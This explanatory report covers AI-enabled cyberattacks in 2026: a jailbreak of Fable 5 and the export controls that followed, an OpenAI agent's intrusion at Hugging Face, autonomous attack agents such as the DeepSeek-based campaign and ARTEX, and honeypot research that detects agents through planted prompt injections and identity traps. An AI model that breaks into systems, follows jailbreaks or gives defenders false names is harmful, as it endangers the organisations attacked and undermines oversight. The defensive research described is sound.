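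The best-known case is Hugging Face, which reportedly could not get an American model to help it investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. That report is accurate, with some qualifications. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the attack logs to frontier models through commercial APIs. The requests contained large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

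Agents running on the substitute model went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days. They reconstructed the order of events and identified the credentials the intruder had touched. According to a later technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the commands the intruder had encrypted. Because the model ran locally, the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

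Hugging Face's first report on the intrusion didn't name the models that refused. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that the later timeline identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, and Saunders also names Anthropic's models. The incident therefore shows only that ordinary accounts with at least one American provider were no use for this job. Other American models might not have refused, and an approved account might have worked.

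Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Saunders quotes, makes the related objection that Hugging Face had not applied to the trusted-access programmes beforehand. This is a fair criticism, but applying might not have solved the problem. In July, Anthropic offered verified access for Opus and Sonnet but not Fable, and required participants to let it retain their data, so Hugging Face would have had to hand over logs full of its own credentials. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the breach (OpenAI, 2026).

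David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face, however, said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. This advice suits its business, which is built around open models, but Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the breach, recommends the same thing. In a commentary for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, he warns that an exception process is no substitute for a tested model.

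Waiting times support him. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, which covers incident response, within two days. That is quick for vetting, but the whole operation that ended at Hugging Face lasted only four and a half days from the agent's first recorded action to its last. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, and Anthropic says high demand is slowing reviews.

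### The June 2026 export-control directive

The US government has also decided who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, it ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

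The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Media reports said the order came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. The act governs exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. It allows the Commerce Department to tell a company, in a private "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

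If Commerce used that power here, it would have had to connect a model's ability to find software flaws with such weapons. Outsiders couldn't check its reasoning because the letter was secret. The scope was also new, since chip letters usually concern particular customers and this one covered every foreigner in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that companies might also need to stop foreign employees from reaching the models through internal software that sends requests to Anthropic.

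The concern was a jailbreak, found by Amazon researchers, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

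Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a transparent process and a technical basis. Just Security asks why the government singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected a connection.

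The public record contains little of the government's side of the technical dispute, and Anthropic was defending its own product. Anthropic's earlier statements make the government's caution easier to understand. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public, and it released Fable 5 one week later. Still, if weaker models already on sale could do what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, removing access to Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

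Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

In return, Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and show them its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued existing cooperation, so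 it is unclear how much was a condition of lifting the controls.

The new classifier also hindered defenders. Anthropic warned that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Hugging Face had its trouble with Fable about two weeks later, though it is unclear whether the classifier was responsible.

Nationality is a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. A ban on foreigners blocks a German hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Such a ban also makes customers abroad less willing to rely on American models. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders worldwide were now wary of depending on a service that could disappear from the global market.

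The government has also acted less formally, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Such a request avoids an abrupt shutdown, but it leaves no formal order for anyone to examine or challenge.

### How much the head start is worth

The best argument for giving a few organisations early access is that much of the world runs the same software. A patch for Linux or Chrome protects everyone who installs it, including people no AI company would vet. A few dozen software makers can therefore do more with an early model than thousands of ordinary businesses. This partly answers the complaint that Glasswing favoured large companies. But patches don't fix an organisation's own mistakes, such as an account with too many privileges, and agents exploit those too.

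Smaller organisations also need access for that kind of work, or a contractor who has it. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. By June, about 200 organisations had been offered Mythos Preview, and others had spent two months lobbying for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

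Access has widened since then. In August Anthropic opened Mythos 5's security abilities to more defenders through partner companies and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits, which ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) says is for open-source developers. Individual researchers can now apply for Defense Access. But a security firm needs separate approval to use the programme for clients, and small organisations that can't afford their own security team depend on such firms. Foreign operators of critical infrastructure face another obstacle if they need the highest tier, because the US government takes part in the review.

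Saunders objects that private companies are deciding who gets access using unpublished criteria, without the appeals and legal duties that come with a state licence. Anthropic's October rules partly address this by listing the evidence the company wants from applicants. But Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it tells rejected applicants only that they may reapply after seven days. The government was no more transparent in June, when it acted through a secret letter and gave Anthropic no detailed reasons.

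The head start is also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which also suggests a short head start. Eight months after Glasswing began, defenders have probably lost most of the lead it gave them.

Companies can create a new lead by restricting each new model, as Anthropic is doing with Mythos 5.2. Meanwhile, any unpatched flaws that earlier models found come within reach of anyone with a cheaper model. A lead of a few months helps a browser maker that can update most of its users automatically much more than it helps a water utility that cannot shut down its control systems to install a patch.

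## What can be done when the attacker runs an open-weight model?

Monitoring and vetting depend on requests passing through the provider's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters (weights), people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer has no record of their requests and no account to close. The downloaded model keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but users can retrain their copy until it stops refusing. The developer's classifiers and investigators don't come with the download. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026, but nobody can switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

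Attackers who use open-weight models don't always run them on their own machines. Some developers also sell access to their models, and an attacker who buys this access sends every request to a company that could read it.

### A campaign that used DeepSeek

In July 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who connected a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness with no safety checks of its own. The hacker sent the agent orders over Telegram. While carrying out one of them, the agent accidentally exposed its entire home directory to the internet. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the team found attack scripts, target lists and session logs there, and could read the instructions the hacker was giving the models.

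In one recovered session, from 7 May, the agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code and used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to find 84 Langflow installations. One ran a vulnerable version, but the attempt failed because the target had neither of the two settings the attack relied on. The agent moved on from Langflow, compared how widely ten product families were used, searched GitHub for popular new attack code and settled on n8n, a program for automating workflows.

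FOFA listed 25,209 n8n installations in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. The attack also needed an upload form that required no login, and the agent found no target that had one. Unit 42 recovered no orders from the hacker after the initial task.

The hacker's manual attacks were more successful. The hacker took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use for remote access, and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. The hacker had also set up several other models.

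| Model and harness | How the hacker reached it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in Hermes Agent | DeepSeek's own API | Chose targets, fetched attack code and attempted break-ins, all of which failed |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | A third-party proxy | Possibly helped to develop attack code; no chat logs survived |
| Claude Opus in Claude Code | The same proxy | Connection tests and one software installation request |
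| GLM-5, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax in Qwen Code | Directly, through an API | Very little, in two sessions |

The agent's advantage over an ordinary script was that it could abandon one product and pick another without being told to. Unit 42 credits it with doing hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, but that is hard to accept, since a script can also check the versions of 40 installations quickly.

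Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 contacted the company. But the hacker had given Codex full access to the folders where they developed attack code, and Unit 42 can't tell whether Codex contributed to the successful attacks.

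The agent's requests went to DeepSeek's own service, so the company was in a position to do the same as OpenAI. Unit 42 does not mention any action by DeepSeek. The attacker therefore needed only a provider that let the requests through, not the privacy that open weights offer.

The same models are popular with users of ARTEX, which has no model of its own and can connect to Claude and GPT as well as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, reports that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on the ARTEX systems that attackers control. These models are capable and fairly cheap, and analysts saw no guardrails when users presented the work as penetration testing. The alert does not give the number of attackers who ran the models on their own hardware.

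Attackers using ARTEX stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. Another ARTEX campaign compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup and exposed more than 2,250 of their clients' systems. The FBI doesn't name the model used in either campaign. Agents using other harnesses have also got further than the one in Zhuhai. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes autonomous break-ins with Cairn, another open-source harness.

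### The UK's warning

The increase in attacks seems to have come quickly. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that there was no sign yet of a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

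Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of harnesses, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency named ARTEX as the harness receiving the most attention and listed five others. It did not publish a count of attacks or say how many involved open models and how many resold access.

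The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools let attackers do nothing that a typical hacker couldn't. The tools were noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future harnesses might be stealthier.

According to the FBI's list of ARTEX techniques, attackers got in through weak administrator passwords, passwords left in the code of web pages, and APIs that didn't require users to log in. Security software on individual machines blocked their attempts to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network. But the agents also looked for Windows machines without one such product, CrowdStrike Falcon, so an organisation that protects most of its machines may still be vulnerable.

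Attacks that good practice would have prevented can still succeed against organisations that fall short of it. The NCSC points out that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Its reassurance also applies to the attacks it had seen by November. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to reassess their risk after two AI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range, which had no planted flaw. If open-weight models reach that level, attackers may be able to use them to find flaws that no patch yet fixes. Exposing fewer systems to the internet would still help, but keeping up with published patches would no longer be enough.

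### How far behind the open models are

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on 1 September. If that lag still holds, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cyber tasks. Those two models came out in late November and mid-December 2025, so the lag was about two months at most. But Kimi was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, skills that matter more against a well-maintained network.

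Many attackers don't seem to need the best model available. The popularity of DeepSeek's cheap Flash models suggests that price matters more than the last few months of progress when targets have weak passwords and unprotected APIs. The lag between open-weight and frontier models mainly protects organisations that have already fixed these basic weaknesses.

### Resold access to closed models

Closed models have a milder version of the same problem. American developers bar users in China, so resellers there run relays that forward customers' requests to American models. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found one package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. At the cheapest relay he tracks, the median price was 97.8% below the official one. The supply chain starts with merchants who obtain accounts. Lenhard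 first saw this kind of abuse when people opened accounts in bulk to collect free credits.

The trade is large, although estimates of its size differ. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a much lower number in its summary, more than 10,800 servers. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's about 30 tenants sell access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

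Most of a reseller's customers are probably not hackers, but hackers can hide among them. The provider sees only the reseller's account, not the person behind each request. If it closes the account, innocent customers lose access too, and the hacker can continue through another account. Stolen API keys cause similar problems.

Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, the provider can still read and refuse requests that come through a reseller. The Zhuhai hacker reached Codex through a proxy, but OpenAI's safeguards still blocked requests. Reselling therefore weakens bans on individuals much more than it weakens classifiers.

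Providers can look for accounts that behave like relays, such as those carrying the work of many unrelated people. Anthropic is expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that break its rules, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Some firms reportedly got round the Claude ban through foreign subsidiaries or cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, so a provider may need help from the companies that distribute its models. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers.

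Arrests will be difficult while the resellers are in China, and new accounts are easy to open. A successful crackdown would also push some hackers towards open-weight models or underground markets. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes markets that sell jailbroken models and ready-made hacking services. The crackdown would still be worth doing as long as closed models are several months ahead, because those hackers would have to use weaker tools.

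### Testing and staged release

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before it publishes the files. When it tests the model at that stage, it needs to assume that users will remove the model's refusals and run it in a good harness, because a test of the unmodified model would measure its tendency to refuse as much as its abilities.

If the results are worrying, the developer can keep the model behind an API, where it can watch for misuse, and publish the weights later. Software makers could use the interval to find and patch flaws, much as Glasswing's members did with Mythos Preview. The delay works only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If one company waits six months but a rival publishes an equivalent after two, attackers are delayed by only two months, and the first company gives up business for the other four without delaying them further.

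Governments could require developers to test open-weight models or delay their release, but the models most popular with ARTEX's attackers come from Chinese companies, which Western governments have little power over. The EU's AI Act covers the most capable open models offered in Europe, but an attacker elsewhere can still download a model that its developer keeps off the European market.

Testing is useful even when it doesn't stop a release. Defenders can use an estimate such as AISI's to judge roughly how many months they have before an ability seen in closed models becomes available to everyone.

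### Removing copies

Sites that host code and models can take down a dangerous file, but the case of ARTEX shows that this may achieve little. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) names its developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. Li denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and removed the code from GitHub himself. By then, the project had been public for about ten weeks and had 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The FBI says the tool continues to spread through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO.

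Most of the control panels counted by late November had appeared after the takedown. Removal came too late to contain the tool, though growth might have been faster without it. Attackers could also switch to another harness, such as HexStrike or Cyber Strike AI, both of which CISA says it has seen in use.

Model weights are much larger files than a harness, so they are less convenient to copy and share. That may slow casual users, but it won't stop a criminal group that needs only one surviving copy. Removing the weights also takes the model away from researchers and security teams who have done nothing wrong.

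### Checking who rents the computers

Large models need expensive chips, which many people rent from cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would miss most of the attackers described here, because someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to train one.

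Identity checks cover more, but a cloud company can verify who a customer is without knowing what they are doing, because running a model to break into networks looks much like running it for customer service. Attackers can also buy their own chips, rent from a small supplier with looser checks, or hijack other people's machines.

The checks may be more useful for the computer that runs the harness. It has to connect to the victim, directly or through other machines, so it can leave an internet address in the victim's records. If the address belongs to a cloud company that verified the customer and recorded who was using it at the time, investigators have a name to start with. This helps more with catching an attacker afterwards than with preventing the attack, and a stolen identity or a chain of proxies can defeat it.

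Companies that sell access to open-weight models can monitor their use more easily because they handle the requests themselves. They could use classifiers and close accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. An attacker could move to a different host or to private hardware, but that costs money and takes some skill. Judging by the Zhuhai case, such measures on DeepSeek's own service would probably inconvenience more attackers than a takedown of the weights would, but it is unclear whether DeepSeek is willing to adopt them.

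### Should developers publish capable models at all?

Defenders use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. A hospital or power company may likewise need a tool that doesn't refuse its requests or send its data elsewhere.

Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's work. Anyone can test GLM-5.2, retrain it or study its internals without asking its maker. With a closed model such as Mythos 5.1, even AISI depends on the developer for early access. Open weights also protect users from losing access, because no single company or government can withdraw a model that people have on their own machines. Since the June export-control order, losing access has been a practical concern for any foreign organisation that relies on an American provider.

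The main argument for limiting the release of open-weight models is that publication can't be undone. Attackers can also put a new model to work faster than defenders can, because an attacker may try a thousand targets and needs only a few successes, while a defender has to test each change in case it breaks something. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to benefit attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

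Much of the disagreement is about how much a new model would add to what anyone can already download. Lawfare agrees with those who say "the genie is out of the bottle", because open models are already very useful for organising attacks. Withholding another model of the same standard would barely affect criminals, who could use the existing ones, but would deny defenders any improvements.

The case for limits is much stronger for the first open-weight model that can match Astra at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened software. Good security practice protects far less against attacks that use such flaws than against those the NCSC has seen so far. Delaying the model's release by a few months would give the makers of browsers and operating systems time to fix the flaws it can find, if the other developers close to that level also waited.

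## How can a defender tell that an intruder is an AI agent?

An organisation under attack cannot see the model's conversation, so it has to judge whether the intruder is an AI agent from the requests it receives and the commands run on its systems. Unit 42 could name DeepSeek and Hermes Agent as the software behind the Zhuhai campaign only because the agent had exposed its own session logs.

*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of decoy systems, divides attackers into scripted bots, AI agents and people. LimaCharlie, a security company, describes agents as faster than a person but slower than a script, with irregular pauses while the model generates its next step.

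Defenders don't always need to know whether an intruder is a human or an AI agent. The security firm Sophos, in *When the attacker is an AI agent*, argues that the same signals catch both, because both exploit flaws, steal credentials and reuse them. But knowing which it is affects what a defender should do next. An agent may have reached several more machines by the time an analyst opens the first alert. It may also fall for different decoys than a human would. Some decoys use a language model to imitate a real system. Bridges and colleagues consider these too expensive to use against scripts and not convincing enough to fool skilled hackers, which leaves agents as their best target.

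### Planted instructions and response times

Most research on the question uses honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do. Ordinary users have no reason to log in to one, so defenders don't have to separate intruders from normal activity.

One of the first honeypots for AI agents went online in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe it in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. It imitated a badly protected server that accepted logins over SSH, a standard way to control a machine remotely. They hid instructions in the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands, a technique known as prompt injection. It works when a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. A script doesn't respond to such text because it doesn't interpret language.

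A person could also follow the planted instruction, so Reworr and Volkov measured response times too. In their laboratory, agents built on GPT-4o took 1.2 seconds on average and typically answered within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds. Ordinary bots responded even faster, in 0.67 seconds on average, so Reworr and Volkov looked for visitors that both followed the instruction and responded quickly.

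The honeypot ran on ten internet addresses in various countries, some with domain names that suggested a sensitive target. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. At least one of the eight may have been a person, since it often took more than ten seconds between commands. The project page, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows a later, undated tally of 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed by both tests.

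Both counts come to roughly one agent per million interactions, but this doesn't mean that agents carried out one attack in a million. A single attacker can produce hundreds of interactions, and the honeypot imitated only one type of service. The test would also count an agent as an ordinary bot if it ignored the planted instruction, which has become a bigger problem as models have improved.

### Why newer models are harder to trick

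In Reworr and Volkov's laboratory tests, a planted instruction disguised as an important message from the user redirected the GPT-4o agents every time. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of attack on five newer models. The planted instruction was to send the name of the agent's model to a web address on the target. In 30 runs, no agent sent its model's real name. The agents sent 27 messages to the address, but these were empty, contained a placeholder or repeated a false name from the instruction.

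A planted instruction can reveal that the visitor understands language, but it can also expose the honeypot. Every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and in 12 of the 21 runs analysed for this, the agent then called the machine a honeypot or a trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operator. A real attacker could then abandon the machine and warn others about it.

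Developers increasingly train models to treat text from tools as information, not orders. Other kinds of planted bait fail for more practical reasons. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 examples, including fake accounts and misleading files, and found that on average they affected fewer than a fifth of the agents' first 20 steps. Six were unrelated to what the agent was investigating at the time, so it ignored them. Five were easy to check, and the agent dropped them after one or two attempts. The last two failed because the agent had already found a better way in.

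### Services that ask for a name

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they removed the instruction and made the request part of the service. They call their decoys shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which soldiers identified their enemies by how they pronounced a word. Each trap offers something valuable but, like many real services, requires information first.

One trap offers credentials for electricity substations through MCP, a standard that agents use to connect to tools. To connect and get the credentials, the caller has to state which model it uses. The real protocol doesn't require this, but the request looks like a normal technical detail. In the comparison with planted instructions, agents gave their model's real name in 14 of 15 runs with this trap. No agent treated the request as hostile during the attack, though two mentioned it afterwards when the researchers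 asked whether anything had seemed suspicious.

*Stinging the Swarm* (Dell'Omo and Voltani, 2026) reports a similar result for industrial systems. The researchers first asked 360 captured agents directly about their identity and goals. Three of the four groups made no real disclosures, and the fourth had orders to recite a cover story. When the same questions were presented as device settings or a diagnostic form, 48% to 98% of agents answered, depending on the group. Dell'Omo and Voltani think this is because the agents' secrecy rules covered conversation, and a form didn't look like one. All the agents used the same modified Llama model, so the result may not apply to other models.

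The first model name an agent gives is often wrong. In 32% of the runs in the main Shibboleth tests, the agent gave at least one false name, usually a placeholder or a model that its developer had retired. Thirteen of the 15 models called themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point. One agent using Grok 4.6 sent 123 connection requests under 69 different names and gave its real one only once. The traps therefore reject placeholders and retired models, and the researchers take the first name that remains. This identified the correct model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% if they took the first name given.

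### How much an answer reveals

Some requests to an agent reveal more than others about which model it runs on. Almost any agent might try the username "admin", but two models asked to explain a planned software change will probably answer differently. Pasquini and colleagues use the term "discriminative power" for their measure of how well a request distinguishes models.

The calculation starts with two attacker configurations, each consisting of a model and a harness. For every possible input x, it compares the probability P(x) that the first configuration would enter it with the probability Q(x) for the second. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the total variation distance:

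TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Discriminative power is the average of this distance over all pairs of different configurations. It is 0 if the configurations all behave identically and 1 if their inputs never overlap, in which case one answer is enough to tell them apart.

Suppose a decoy asks only for a username, and three configurations choose between two options with these hypothetical probabilities:

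| Configuration | "admin" | "root" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 90% |

The distance between A and B is ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Between A and C it is 0.7, and between B and C it is 0.5, so the discriminative power of the request is about 0.47. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, a defender who knew these probabilities could tell them apart 60% of the time from a single login. For A and C the figure would be 85%.

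A request for a paragraph can score close to 1, because two models will rarely write exactly the same paragraph. But defenders don't know the probability of every possible paragraph and have only a few samples from each model, so their accuracy will be lower than the score suggests.

Because Pasquini and colleagues can't calculate the score for free text either, they run simulated attacks on each new trap and ask an AI judge to sort the resulting records by attacker. They also question the attacking agents afterwards about what made them suspicious. Another agent then uses the judge's results and these answers to improve the trap.

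### Identifying a model by its writing

An agent that connects to the MCP trap has to write several short texts, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to reverse the change. The researchers break these into sequences of two to five characters and give less weight to sequences that every model uses. They average the results for the whole attack, compare them with a stored profile of each known model, and pick the model whose profile is closest. They need only a few sample attacks to add a new model.

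When the agent hasn't given a valid name, the researchers use its writing. Their main tests covered 15 models, three harnesses (plus a fourth for Claude Opus 5 only) and seven tasks, from finding flaws to installing a way back in.

| Trap | Correct model from the name alone | From the writing alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Change desk, where agents message one another | 90% | 54% | 92% |
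| SSH server | 84% | No text collected | – |

A random guess would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing contains useful evidence, but most of the accuracy comes from the names. Combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% when the researchers tested the method on a harness or type of task left out of the stored profiles.

An attacker can easily tell an agent to give a false name. When the researchers did this with six models, the agents obeyed in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Identifying the models from their writing was still accurate 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because this test used fewer models and only one task.

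The combined method also failed, because it accepted any valid name. The researchers suggest accepting a name only if they have a writing profile for that model, which raised accuracy in the false-name test from 8% to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models without a profile. The method would still accept a false name if it belonged to a model with a profile.

Defenders can also improve on the 2024 timing test by comparing a visitor's speed with the amount of work done, such as the length of the text written. In one recorded session, an agent using Kimi K3 took three to nine seconds to write each text, which was too slow to count as an agent under the old threshold. But some of the texts were paragraphs that most people would need a minute or more to type.

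### Identifying the harness

The harness has little effect on how a model writes, but it controls what the model sees and how its commands run, so it leaves different traces. Pasquini and colleagues built another trap that tests for three of these traces without asking the agent anything.

Some harnesses hide parts of passwords and access tokens before passing a tool's output to the model. The trap leaks a password and two tokens, each in a different format. Hermes Agent shortens both tokens, OpenClaw hides the password and one token, and OpenCode and Claude Code leave all three intact. When the agent tries to log in, the defender can see which credential it uses and whether part of it is missing.

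The trap also holds one request open for 150 seconds. Some harnesses end the command after a fixed time, and others leave it running while the model does something else. Finally, it checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another, because harnesses differ in whether they run commands in parallel.

The researchers used the source code of about twenty harnesses to predict how each would behave. In tests on four of them, they identified the right harness in 92% of runs. Clear evidence settled 44% of the runs and was never wrong. In another 47%, they relied on weaker clues that the model could have produced, for instance by choosing to send its requests one at a time. They tested Claude Code only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the differences they found for it may come from the model rather than the harness.

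Dell'Omo and Voltani also used a diagnostic form to ask attackers what software they were running. The agents named obviously invented organisations, such as "ABC Corporation", but the researchers believe the software details were accurate. That is doubtful, because all the agents came from one experiment but gave nine different answers, so at least some may have been guessing.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

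Another system, Trace, has a higher published accuracy than Shibboleth. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it identifies the model behind an agent from the commands the agent types on a honeypot, and it was right in 98% of sessions. But it had to choose among only seven models, each from a different family, and all the attacks followed a single scenario. The test sessions also closely resembled those used to build it. Telling apart 15 models, some from the same family, on unfamiliar tasks is harder.

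Tests like this are called closed-set because every attacker is on a list the defender already has. Real defenders will meet models they have never seen. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that browse websites, uses a more realistic open-set test. It leaves one agent out of the training data, and the classifier has to label that agent as unknown. Shibboleth's writing comparison can't do this, since it always chooses the closest known model. The declared name, if true, can still identify an unfamiliar model.

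The laboratory attackers were also unrepresentative in some ways. Many of the strongest closed models refused to carry out the attacks, so Pasquini and colleagues could include few of them. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent that the trap identified as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness was in the laboratory tests. But nobody knows for certain what these attackers were using, so the deployment can't show whether the method is as accurate as it was in the laboratory.

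Agents can also learn to recognise decoys, so defenders have to keep changing them.

Even a correct result doesn't identify the person responsible. Two unrelated criminals who both run ARTEX with the same DeepSeek model could leave nearly identical traces. A shared fingerprint may help investigators decide which attacks to compare, but they need other evidence, such as a reused server or a stolen file, to connect the attacks.

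### Keeping agents away from the real target

Some decoys are meant mainly to protect the real system. AgentSnare, for example, adds a fake maintenance login to a web application and advertises it in places that intruders often check. The login leads to an imitation computer. If the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one to fit what the agent has already seen. Ordinary software then stores the file so its contents are the same if the agent returns. The language model runs on one graphics card, and a typical command takes about 0.16 seconds.

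Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on 15 web applications with four attacking models, giving each model three attempts at each application. Almost half of the agents' tool calls went to the decoy. Agents reported completing the task 724 times, and 648 of those reports relied on evidence from the decoy. No agent broke into the real application, whereas without a defence they had succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. With the planted bait described earlier, the number was still 29.

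However, the real application remained reachable, and each attempt ended after 200 tool calls. An attacker that could make more calls might eventually return to the real application.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) adds a fake web address that normal visitors wouldn't use. A language model answers the intruder's requests, and its replies look more promising the longer the agent persists. The researchers tested eight attack programs, each with two models and three runs per model. Successful attacks fell from 46 to 38 out of 48. The decoy made little or no difference to most of the programs, as two of them accounted for six of the eight runs it stopped.

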